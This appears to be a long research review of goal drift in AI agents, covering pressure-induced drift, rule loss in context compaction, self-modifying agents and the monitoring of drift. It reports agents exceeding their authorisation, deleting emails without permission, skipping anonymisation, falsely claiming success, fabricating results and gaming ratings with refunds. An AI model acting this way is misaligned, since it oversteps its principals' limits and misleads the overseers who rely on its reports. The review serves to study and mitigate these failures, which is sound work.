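The drift score depends on the whole current portfolio, so old holdings can outweigh good new decisions. Suppose an agent with a profit goal inherits $80 million of environmental shares and puts $20 million of new money into profitable ones. The formula gives a high drift score, 0.5 − 0.5 × (20 − 80)/100 = 0.8, even though every purchase the agent made matched its goal.

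The cost-cutter could fail in the same way. Suppose it moves the backups to cheap, slow storage in October, and in November the firm tells it that fast recovery matters more than savings. It might then choose fast storage for every new backup but leave the old ones in slow storage. Anyone who checked only its latest commands would see nothing wrong.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to queue insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The pressure, which included patients dying, favoured treating the sickest first. They scored drift as the share of insured-uninsured pairs that were in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs. A queue that starts with one uninsured patient and ends with the other has two pairs in the wrong order, so it scores 0.5.

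Most models recovered much better from GPT-4o-mini's history in the emergency room than at the fund, and only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably after taking over a run under pressure. The researchers think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. It may also help that the agent can put the whole queue in the right order at the next step, without having to unwind old positions. However, two models that had held their goal at the fund were less steady under ordinary pressure in the emergency room. These differences are tentative because each test had only five runs.

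The emergency room example also shows a problem with the word "drift". Most people would prefer the agent to treat the sickest patients first, but these scores measure departure from the assigned goal, whether or not that goal was good.

### Pressure from the surroundings

Arike and colleagues noticed that messages caused the most drift when they appealed to a model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest. For example, an email explaining how pensioners would benefit from higher returns caused more drift than a blunt demand.

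In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in programming. They gave agents 12 coding tasks and a standing instruction, such as to make a payment service faster by skipping a repeated security check. Comments in the code argued against the instruction. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in all ten runs. The researchers shuffled the tasks between runs, so the later ones weren't simply harder. GPT-5 mini drifted far less when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

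GPT-5 mini is also one of the two models that recovered most reliably at the simulated fund. A model's resistance to drift can therefore vary with its instruction. It can stay steady when the instruction is emphatic and harmless, but drift within a dozen steps when the instruction conflicts with something it was trained to protect.

Drift towards security is still a risk, because anyone who can edit the code can exploit it by inventing a security concern. Drift can also make a system less cautious. Comments about the value of detailed data led Grok Code Fast 1 to stop anonymising personal records, although its instructions required it to anonymise them.

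Actions alone can mislead about how far an agent has drifted. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested an agent that searched a list of contacts and emailed some of them. Under sustained pressure, the agent ran at least one search without a required restriction in all 15 runs, which brought in up to 213 people it had no permission to contact. It emailed such people in only two runs, so an auditor would have to read the searches as well as the sent emails to find the problem in the other 13.

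Departures like these also tend to recur on the same task. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authorisation in 57% of runs. On tasks where it did so at least once in four attempts, it did so in about 86% of attempts on average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors on long tasks are mostly random, though a rate per run doesn't measure whether the agent got worse during a run.

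### Rules that disappear from summaries

When the text nears the limit of the context window, most agent software has the model summarise its work so far, deletes the original and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the rule is no longer in the agent's input at all, rather than just being given too little weight.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, when it received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary produced by compaction kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%).

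*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports almost the same figure from a similar experiment with seven models. The agents never broke a rule while they could see its original text, but they broke it 30% of the time after compaction. The rate was 38% when the summary omitted the rule and zero when the summary kept it. One summary without the rule led to violations 60% of the time, and the violations stopped when Chen added the rule back.

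Compaction raised violations of a company's own policies, such as a $100 spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. The cost-cutter would probably still refuse to publish customer records after compaction, but it would be much more likely to break the rule that it must leave the payment servers alone.

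Both the model writing the summary and the model acting on it affect how often the rules are broken. GLM-5.1 broke them 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Chen's conclusion that only the model writing the summary matters goes too far, because with the same DeepSeek summaries, violations ranged from 33% when Claude was the agent to 93% when DeepSeek was.

These experiments used short or artificial histories and mostly small models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on programming jobs that lasted hours and had three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the software included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. The model writes each summary from the previous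 one, so it cannot recover a rule that has been dropped.

Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing an average of 2.7 of the three rules, while those by Opus 4.6 were missing 0.5. This difference between models probably explains why the losses slow down. If every summary lost 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, fewer than 3% would survive ten summaries, but about 36% survived.

In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' main tests, which inserted rules into long and often unrelated conversations. The coding summaries dropped only 6% of the requests about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. The model can also recover a program's purpose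 by rereading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the deleted text.

The loss of rules is hard to notice because the work goes on as well as before. For the two models with the largest context windows, more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to task scores. But missing rules don't explain all misconduct, since in these runs the cheating began before the first summary.

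### Forgetting a plan and misreading it

Two different faults can look like goal drift. Suppose the cost-cutter plans to keep forty machines in reserve for Christmas. It might forget the plan and delete them, or it might remember to keep "the reserve" but come to believe that this means a different group of machines. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) calls the first fault commitment drift and the second binding drift. The distinction matters because repeating "keep the reserve" would help only with commitment drift. For binding drift, the agent needs a list of the machines.

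Arjmandi tried to separate two failures, departing from a plan and making binding errors, in an agent that plays puzzle games. Ordinary program code stored the agent's plan and tracked the objects in it. When the stored plan was switched off, the agent's rate of departure from the plan rose from 0 to 1, while its binding errors stayed at zero.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. In the runs without the store, the software still worked out a plan for comparison but never showed it to the agent, so the agent's failure to follow the plan isn't evidence of forgetting. Binding errors stayed at zero even when Arjmandi removed the part meant to prevent them, because other code made them impossible. The main result comes from one game with three runs per condition, and the agent didn't complete a single level in 52 runs.

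### Changes of character

Developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, but the underlying model can imitate many other characters. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They then calculated the direction from the average role's activations to the default assistant's. A model's position along this "Assistant Axis" indicates how close it is to its usual character.

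In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Models that had moved away were more likely to answer harmful requests. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

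The movement was less gradual than the word "drift" suggests. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model in an emotional conversation is therefore probably responding mostly to what the user is writing now, and returning to ordinary work would probably reverse the movement.

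Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit this drift by pushing a model's activations back up whenever they fell below a set level on the axis. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that asked the model to play a dangerous character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. For an agent that works on server bills, a change of character looks like the least worrying form of drift, although the study covered conversations, not agents with tools.

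### Newer models on longer jobs

Nobody seems to have repeated the fund simulation on models released since mid-2026. The closest evidence comes from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 built 3D computer games from an empty folder. A typical build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the model, and the longest took more than 14,000 calls to the model. The development logs show that the agents rarely lost track of the goal, though even the best met less than two-thirds of the functional requirements.

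That is encouraging, and it fits Menon and colleagues' finding that newer models hold a clear goal well. But in a game project the goal never changes, nobody argues against it, and most of what the agent needs to remember is in its files. By Salle and colleagues' argument, these conditions make drift unlikely to show. The project doesn't test whether the agent would still follow a spoken "don't touch that" six hours later.

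### What reduces drift

Clear instructions are the simplest remedy, and they can work surprisingly well. They had a large effect at the simulated fund. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* also compared a specific statement of the agent's purpose with a vague one, under the same pressure. The agent emailed people outside its remit in 4 of 15 runs with the specific statement and in 13 of 15 with the vague one, but its searches went too far in every run with either statement. In Menon and colleagues' inherited runs, spelling out that the budget included existing shares helped GPT-5-mini a lot and most other models little or not at all.

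Reminders help too. Gamage found that repeating the rules before compliance became unreliable restored it. In the email experiment, restating the rule straight after compaction cut the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. Chen copied the rule word for word into the context after every summary. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in all seven models. The results may differ because Chen's rules were flat bans, whereas an agent that has to wait for permission might take "continue" as permission.

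Wang and colleagues automated the choice of which sentences to copy, using a separate program that picks out a user's constraints and attaches them to each summary. The program kept more than 90% of the constraints. A rule's position in the context also matters. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions at the top of the context that the software did not summarise. When the same rule was in an ordinary user message, the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points.

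Restarting with an empty context should remove bad examples. The newer models at the fund drifted much less without GPT-4o-mini's history, but the evidence for restarting is mostly indirect. A restart can also lose the rules, as in compaction, where the agent continues from a summary that may omit them. A sensible restart would include the original instructions in full and a factual record of the work so far. Even then, the agent would have to find and undo earlier mistakes, which many models failed to do with the old shares.

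The most elaborate remedy is a second agent that watches the first and intervenes when it goes off course. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained such an agent to supervise a small model answering questions with a search engine. Without a supervisor, the small model averaged 42.7 points out of 100 across seven sets of questions. An untrained supervisor added 1.8 points and a trained one added 6.7, with about one intervention per question. After the same kind of training, a supervisor that planned the work in advance added about 3.2 points, and one that checked the answer at the end added about 2.2.

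Adding another model to watch an agent doesn't automatically improve results. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that commented every time one agent passed work to another lowered the average score by 7.1 points and more than doubled the number of steps. The trained supervisor raised the score by 5.3 points in the same position.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from correcting drift. The supervisor was a stronger model than the agent it supervised, so some of the gain may have come from its being better at choosing searches. The drift in this study was mostly the agent searching again for something it had already found. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether the supervisor could stop an agent from breaking a rule that had dropped out of the agent's context. The supervisor could do that only if it still had the rule itself.

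## Does drift build up or correct itself?

Whether drift builds up depends on how often an agent goes off course and how quickly it returns. A per-step error rate measures only the first, so it can't distinguish an agent that returns after two steps, having lost almost nothing, from one that never returns and spends the rest of its run on the wrong thing.

### Compounding and recovery

Suppose the cost-cutting agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. The agent completes a 100-step job 37% of the time if it is 99% reliable per step, and 90% of the time if it is 99.9% reliable.

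Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the longest job that an agent can finish with a given chance of success, s:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

With a 50% chance of success, a run can last 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a short test, allows a job ten times as long. People often cite compounding errors as a reason to expect long runs to fail, but the same arithmetic also explains how such runs could become practical quite suddenly.

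In most work, an agent can recover from some mistakes. Suppose instead, then, that the agent leaves its course with probability 0.01 at each step and, once off course, returns with probability r at each step. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so 0.01 times the share of time on course equals r times the share off course. The long-run share of time off course is therefore 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + r).

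| Chance of returning at each step (r) | Off course after 10 steps | Off course after 100 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 0 | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |

All three agents leave their course equally often, but they behave very differently over long runs. After ten steps, an agent that will eventually spend half its time on course looks almost the same as one that will never return to it. A short test can measure how often an agent leaves its course, but it provides very little information about recovery if recovery is slow.

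Returning to course doesn't undo the damage, and even the best agent in the table spends about 50 of every 1,000 steps off course. The formula also assumes that both probabilities stay constant, which is doubtful for language models.

### Learning from an expert who never slips

Robotics researchers studied this problem long before anyone built agents on language models. Researchers often train a robot to copy an expert, such as a human driver. The expert stays near the middle of the lane, so the training data contain no examples of how to get back from the verge. Once the robot makes a mistake, it faces a situation it has never seen, and it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run.

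Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how much errors can build up when a learner imitates an expert. Suppose the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, and each wrong step adds at most 1 to its loss. Over T steps, the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. Its total loss can therefore exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, and in some problems the gap does grow with the square of T.

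*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, the researchers record the situations it reaches, and the expert labels each one with the right action. The researchers add these examples to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat. The extra loss is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

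With an error rate (ε) of 0.1% and a run (T) of 1,000 steps, T²ε is 1,000, so every step could go wrong. If a mistake takes at most three steps (u) to correct, uTε is only 3. Doubling the length of the run would quadruple T²ε but only double uTε.

The improvement depends on u, which depends as much on the world as on the learner. A driver who drifts onto the verge can be back in the lane within seconds, so u is small. If the mistake takes the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and training on the learner's own mistakes gives no better guarantee than before. For the cost-cutter, u is small when it wrongly switches off a machine but very large when it wrongly deletes one.

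A language model trained only to continue other people's text is roughly in the position of the first robot. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts is closer to DAgger, because training then includes the consequences of the model's own mistakes, although the model gets a score instead of an expert's correction.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested what language models do after a mistake, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. That implies an average accuracy of about 95% per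 turn, so the model got worse as it went along.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect, so scale largely solved the problem of length. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and scale did not remove it. It fits the copying of past behaviour that Arike and colleagues suspected at the simulated fund.

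Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier mistakes, at least in the Qwen3 models. With thinking mode on, these models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a fully correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models towards correct answers rather than the most likely continuation. The software also removed earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

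Telling models to recheck their totals at every turn helped Gemma models at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, though this suits a task where only the latest total is needed.

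The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A model unaffected by its past errors makes fewer new ones, but the old error stays in the total for good. In terms of the recovery formula, reasoning reduced the chance of going off course, but the test did not measure recovery (r). Menon and colleagues' inherited runs did test recovery, and some models that reasoned first still fell short.

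Self-conditioning is also a feedback loop, but it doesn't necessarily cause runaway errors. Suppose an agent's chance of error at the next step is 1% plus k times the share of its past steps that were wrong. Its error rate then settles at 1% ÷ (1 − k), which is 2% if k is 0.5, 10% if k is 0.9, and 100% if k is 0.99. Sinha and colleagues showed that the effect exists, but nobody knows the value of k for an agent doing ordinary work.

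The researchers looked for this pattern in failed runs from three more realistic tests. Judging from other people's notes on each failure, they estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks described in text. These estimates are uncertain because an agent that repeats a useless search may be copying its earlier actions, or may have failed to find an alternative.

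### Drift that levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift usually settles at a limited level. In one test, a model rewrote a passage eight times under fixed rules (three bullet points, an academic tone and 100 to 200 words) while the user kept asking for a more conversational version. In another, models played the customers of a simulated shop or airline for about ten turns. At each turn, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the model's next-word predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which also had the original goal. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing.

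Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer test reduced the average gap by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. Another model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals rose by 16% to 27%.

To estimate where drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the rewriting test:

change in the gap = a + b × current gap

If b is negative, large gaps tend to shrink, and the change is zero when the gap equals −a ÷ b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the change is zero at a gap of 20.4. Reminders lowered this level to 17.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the researchers describe a consistent fall.

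These fits are weak evidence that something pulls a drifting model back. If the gap were pure noise around a fixed average, with no turn influencing the next, b would be about −1, and three of the six published values are within 0.05 of that. Values near −1 are still reassuring because they mean nothing is accumulating, but they don't show recovery. With only eight turns, even a series that wandered freely would usually produce a negative b. The level of 17.6 can't be a resting point if the fit is right, because its b of −2.44 would make each swing away from that level 44% larger than the last.

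The bigger limitation is that the conversations lasted only eight to ten turns. That corresponds to the first column of the table above, where slow recovery and no recovery look the same. The models were also fairly small and old. The study is good evidence that drift doesn't always grow from the first turn onwards, but it can't show what happens to an agent after several thousand steps.

Rath (2026) is much more pessimistic. In the simulation described in *Agent Drift*, teams of agents begin to drift after a median of 73 interactions and then get worse at an increasing rate. The simulation used 847 workflows with synthetic labels, so these figures follow from its built-in assumptions and don't tell us when real agents drift. Rath says plainly in the abstract that the results are simulated, but the discussion of limitations refers to data from financial services and observation windows of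 up to 18 months, which makes the figures easy to mistake for field measurements.

### Running a vending machine

Simulations of running a business last long enough for agents' performance to collapse and, occasionally, recover. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had up to 2,000 messages in which to order stock by email, set prices and send a second agent to fill the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in one of those runs.

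The collapses usually began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. The second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in one run Claude declared the business closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to report the fee to the FBI. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them.

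By the standard of the imitation-learning results, these mistakes were easy to recover from, since a competent operator could have corrected them the same day, but the agents rarely did. One exception was a run in which Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date on an old email that the goods had been delivered, and it started selling again. So r was not zero, but an agent that takes 800 messages to recover will spend most of a long run off course.

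The software kept reminding stalled agents to continue their mission, but this did little because it didn't correct the false belief about a delivery that had stalled them. An automatic stock check after every failed delivery might have worked better.

Later models last longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that covers a full simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported results from a contest between three agents with competing machines. Claude Opus 5 came first with an average year-end balance of $11,182. An average that high would be unlikely if most runs had collapsed in the first few weeks. The balance is still far below the benchmark makers' estimate of $63,000 for a strong human strategy, although that estimate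 is for the version without rivals.

A final balance doesn't show whether an agent stayed on course throughout or often went off course and recovered each time. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark that follows agents across several vending sites, also notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Nobody seems to have published how long current agents take to recover from a mistake, which would be the most useful figure here. Recovery can also come from people. Anthropic reports that its real vending business had a rough start and seems to have stabilised after the company changed the set-up, such as by giving the agent software for keeping track of customers.

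### When a restart brings the error back

Restarting an agent with an empty context window can force it back on course. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and never returns unaided. If it is restarted every 50 steps, it spends about 22% of its time off course on average. Without restarts, that share would climb towards 100%. Restarting works because the error exists only in the text that the restart deletes.

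Many newer agents save notes about past jobs, write reusable tools, edit their own instructions or retrain on their own output. A restart loads all of this back in, including any mistakes. If the cost-cutter has saved a note that machines with no traffic are safe to delete, every new run will start from that assumption.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the compounding formula to agents that modify themselves. If each round of self-modification removes 1% of an agent's remaining compliance with safety rules, about 40% is gone after 50 rounds, although no single round would look alarming. This arithmetic holds only if no round restores what an earlier one removed (the r = 0 case, with rounds in place of steps), although the paper describes it as universal.

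Three studies have measured how safety changes when agents learn from ordinary work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had a coding agent write down strategies from three rounds of software repairs, and let another system rearrange its own workflow to score better on programming problems. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models memories of harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful requests. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let a personal assistant rewrite its instructions, memory or tools while it did errands, and compared it with a copy that could not change itself.

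| What the agent could change | Measure | Before, or without changes | After, or with changes | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| Memory (GPT-4o) | Harmful web requests carried out | 37% | 50% | Zhao and colleagues |
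| Memory (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Harmful web requests carried out | 17% | 23% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Instructions, memory or tools (three models) | Safety tests failed | 24% | 32% | Das and colleagues |

In the first row, the coding agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but the share of harmful requests it successfully carried out rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In many of the other cases, it neither refused nor did what the request asked.

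Das and colleagues also report a much larger difference, with the self-modifying agents failing 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanged copies failing none. But the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged copies would pass, which explains the zero. The figures in the table cover all 3,435 attempts made during the search, in which the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 times and the unchanged copies 833 times. Because the researchers were looking for failures, even these figures don't estimate how often an assistant would fail in normal use. Only the self-modifying agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged copy failed in 242, so self-modification sometimes prevents failures too.

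### Lessons about finishing

Zhao and colleagues found that harmless memories made an agent less safe because of their content, rather than because they made the prompt longer. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra description of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, almost the same as its original 37%. With memories it had built up during use, it carried out 51%.

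Their explanation is that the memories record how to complete tasks but not when to stop, so each one gives the agent another example of carrying on. Retrieving more memories at once made GPT-4o less safe, even though each memory was harmless. Some of the decline in safety, however, reflected greater competence. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe responses occurred mainly because the memories had taught the model the right output format, so harmful actions that had previously failed now worked.

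The workflow result has a similar cause. The optimised workflow generated three answers and combined them. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step was biased towards more detailed answers, which are more dangerous when the request is for malicious code.

When Zhao and colleagues included memories of refused requests, agents became safer but also began to refuse harmless tasks.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

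The decline in safety does not seem to reverse without help. In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, unsafe behaviour rose soon after the agents began to save memories and then levelled off, and none of the seven models returned to its starting level. In longer runs, of more than 800 steps, safety continued to fall. The plateau in the shorter runs is bounded drift in Dongre and colleagues' sense, but it is still a problem if the agent stays at a level of unsafe behaviour that its owner would not have accepted.

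Shao and colleagues found that models that retrained on tasks they had made up became less safe gradually over 200 training steps. A customer-service agent with a growing memory instead behaved steadily for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began treating refunds as the way to earn good ratings. This was a single simulated run with ten test questions, so the timing means little, but it illustrates how one memory entry can change an agent's later behaviour. The agent drifted because it over-optimised the rating, which was a proxy for good service.

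Self-made tools may be the hardest case. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of jobs in which a tool written for the first could be unsafe in the second. On average, 65.5% of the second jobs went wrong, though there is no "before" figure for comparison. In Das and colleagues' selected tests, agents that could change their tools failed 56% of the time, compared with 39% for agents that could change their instructions and 37% for those that could change their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked it to. An agent that later uses such a tool can reason sensibly and still leak the details, because the fault is in the code.

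Correct feedback can also cause harm. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describes an agent that learned to ask the user for missing information instead of guessing, and eventually asked in 60.8% of test runs. Its next tasks always supplied everything it needed and penalised unnecessary questions. The agent rewrote its instructions, memory and skill files so that it would act immediately. When the researchers retested it on tasks with missing information, it asked only 8.5% of the time. The feedback was right for the new tasks, but none of them gave the agent a reason to keep asking when information was missing.

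### Going back to an earlier copy

Simple repairs have recovered only part of the lost safety. The refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' coding agent rose from 54.4% to 66.9% when it was told to treat its memories as references and decide independently, still far below the original 99.4%. A short round of safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its rate before self-training.

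The more thorough remedy is to restore the agent's memory, tools and instructions from a saved copy, so that later changes don't survive a restart. The agent then also loses anything useful it has learned since the copy was made. In Das and colleagues' selected tests, the self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of tasks and the unchanged ones 35.7%, so a firm would lose a real improvement each time it restored a copy. The firm would also have to know which copy to use. The refund agent's copy from round 50 would have been fine, but by round 60 it was too late. The firm couldn't have learned this from the agent's ratings, because high ratings had caused the drift.

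## Why are failures harder to detect when feedback is removed?

Corrective feedback reveals errors as well as correcting them. When a firm stops checking an agent's work, failures that somebody would have stopped can grow, and the firm loses the evidence that they exist. For example, an owner who looked only at the refund agent's ratings could neither notice nor correct its drift.

An autopilot can hide a fault by correcting its effects. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot kept the plane from turning right until it could compensate no further. The crew then had no time to work out what was wrong, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, an autopilot was compensating for a fuel leak without alerting the crew when the flight engineer noticed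 an odd gauge reading. Rather than less automation, Norman suggests that an autopilot could report when it is correcting more than usual.

An agent may also depend on a reviewer to get back on course. The agent that leaves its course at 1% of steps, for example, may return with a probability of 0.19 at each step only because a reviewer catches it. If so, removing the reviewer raises its chance of being off course after 100 steps from 5% to 63%, and leaves nobody checking its work who could detect the increase.

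### When the agent's report is the only record

If nobody measures the result independently, the firm has to rely on the agent's report. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs from a simulated customer-service test. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, the agent falsely claimed success in 45% and 48% of failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. Advani treats this difference as an observation, not proof that checking caused it, because only one set of tasks let the customer check.

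*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because the same models attempted the same computer-aided design tasks with and without enforced verification. Without it, they claimed to have finished 153 of 156 attempts, but only 64% of those claims were true. In 22 attempts, the design looked valid but failed at least one check of its content. Enforced verification reduced these silent failures to five or fewer in 156 attempts.

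Agents sometimes invent the results they report. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), researchers made an agent's tools fail, and between 6% and 26% of runs ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. The agent had usually accepted the bad data as soon as it saw it, before retrying anything.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar case in a personal assistant that Wu runs. A logging bug saved an error page where the assistant expected news, and the language model turned it into an analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. Wu's automated tests found nothing wrong. Wu also discovered 67 checks that had been running on empty text for months. A broken check looks the same as a working check that has found no problems, unless someone deliberately introduces a fault to see whether the check detects it.

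### Failures that lower the bill

A failure that raises the proxy looks like progress. In the staff-time example, an alarm set to sound when the objective falls would never go off. Automated code tests can mislead in the same way. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed 1,030 runs by coding agents and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which standard checks missed a security flaw.

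Monitoring only the proxy also means that the failures left uncorrected are the ones that don't make the proxy worse. Suppose the cost-cutting agent makes 100 harmful changes, of which 50 raise the bill and 50 lower it. The firm notices the 50 that raise the bill and reverses them. The other 50 appear in the accounts as savings, so the firm cannot tell from the accounts that they are harmful.

It could investigate unusually large savings as well as losses. That would catch some of the remaining failures, but inspectors would also have to check the agent's best work.

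### Changes too slow for the alarm

Suppose an alarm sounds when an agent's error rate is at least 20% higher than it was the week before. If the rate rises by 5% a week, the alarm never sounds, even though the rate will be more than twelve times its starting level after a year.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for detecting such changes, distinguishes a sliding reference window, which moves forward with the data, from a fixed one. An alarm with a fixed reference, which compared each week with the first, would sound in the fifth week. But a fixed reference goes out of date when the work changes for good reasons, such as a seasonal rush, and the alarm then sounds when nothing is wrong.

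Noise makes small changes hard to detect, whatever reference the firm uses. A standard test needs about 2,300 checked tasks from each week to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 1% from one of 2%. To tell 1% from 1.05%, it needs about 640,000 from each week. If the firm has stopped checking results, it can't run this test because it doesn't know which tasks were errors. It can only watch for changes in behaviour, such as how many commands the agent gives.

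Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested alarms with a fixed reference on simulated robots. Hong added a steadily growing error to the robots' readings of their own speed, and the alarms were designed to go off when predictions became worse than before. Over a narrow range of drift speeds, the alarms went from almost never detecting the drift to almost always detecting it. Below that range, they classed the drift as normal variation. Each test ended 700 steps after the drift began, so longer tests would probably have detected some of the slower drift.

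By contrast, a one-legged robot at one drift speed fell after an average of 25 steps, while the alarm needed about 50 steps of data. This robot often fell even with almost no drift, so it is an extreme case, but it shows that a system can fail too quickly for an alarm to help.

### Errors that later steps build on

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces an error through a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another overlooked *Demon Slayer*, tenth in the table, and put the eleventh film in its place. At step 19, the answer was given as five films instead of six. The last step followed correctly from what came before it, so a reviewer who checked only that step would have found no mistake.

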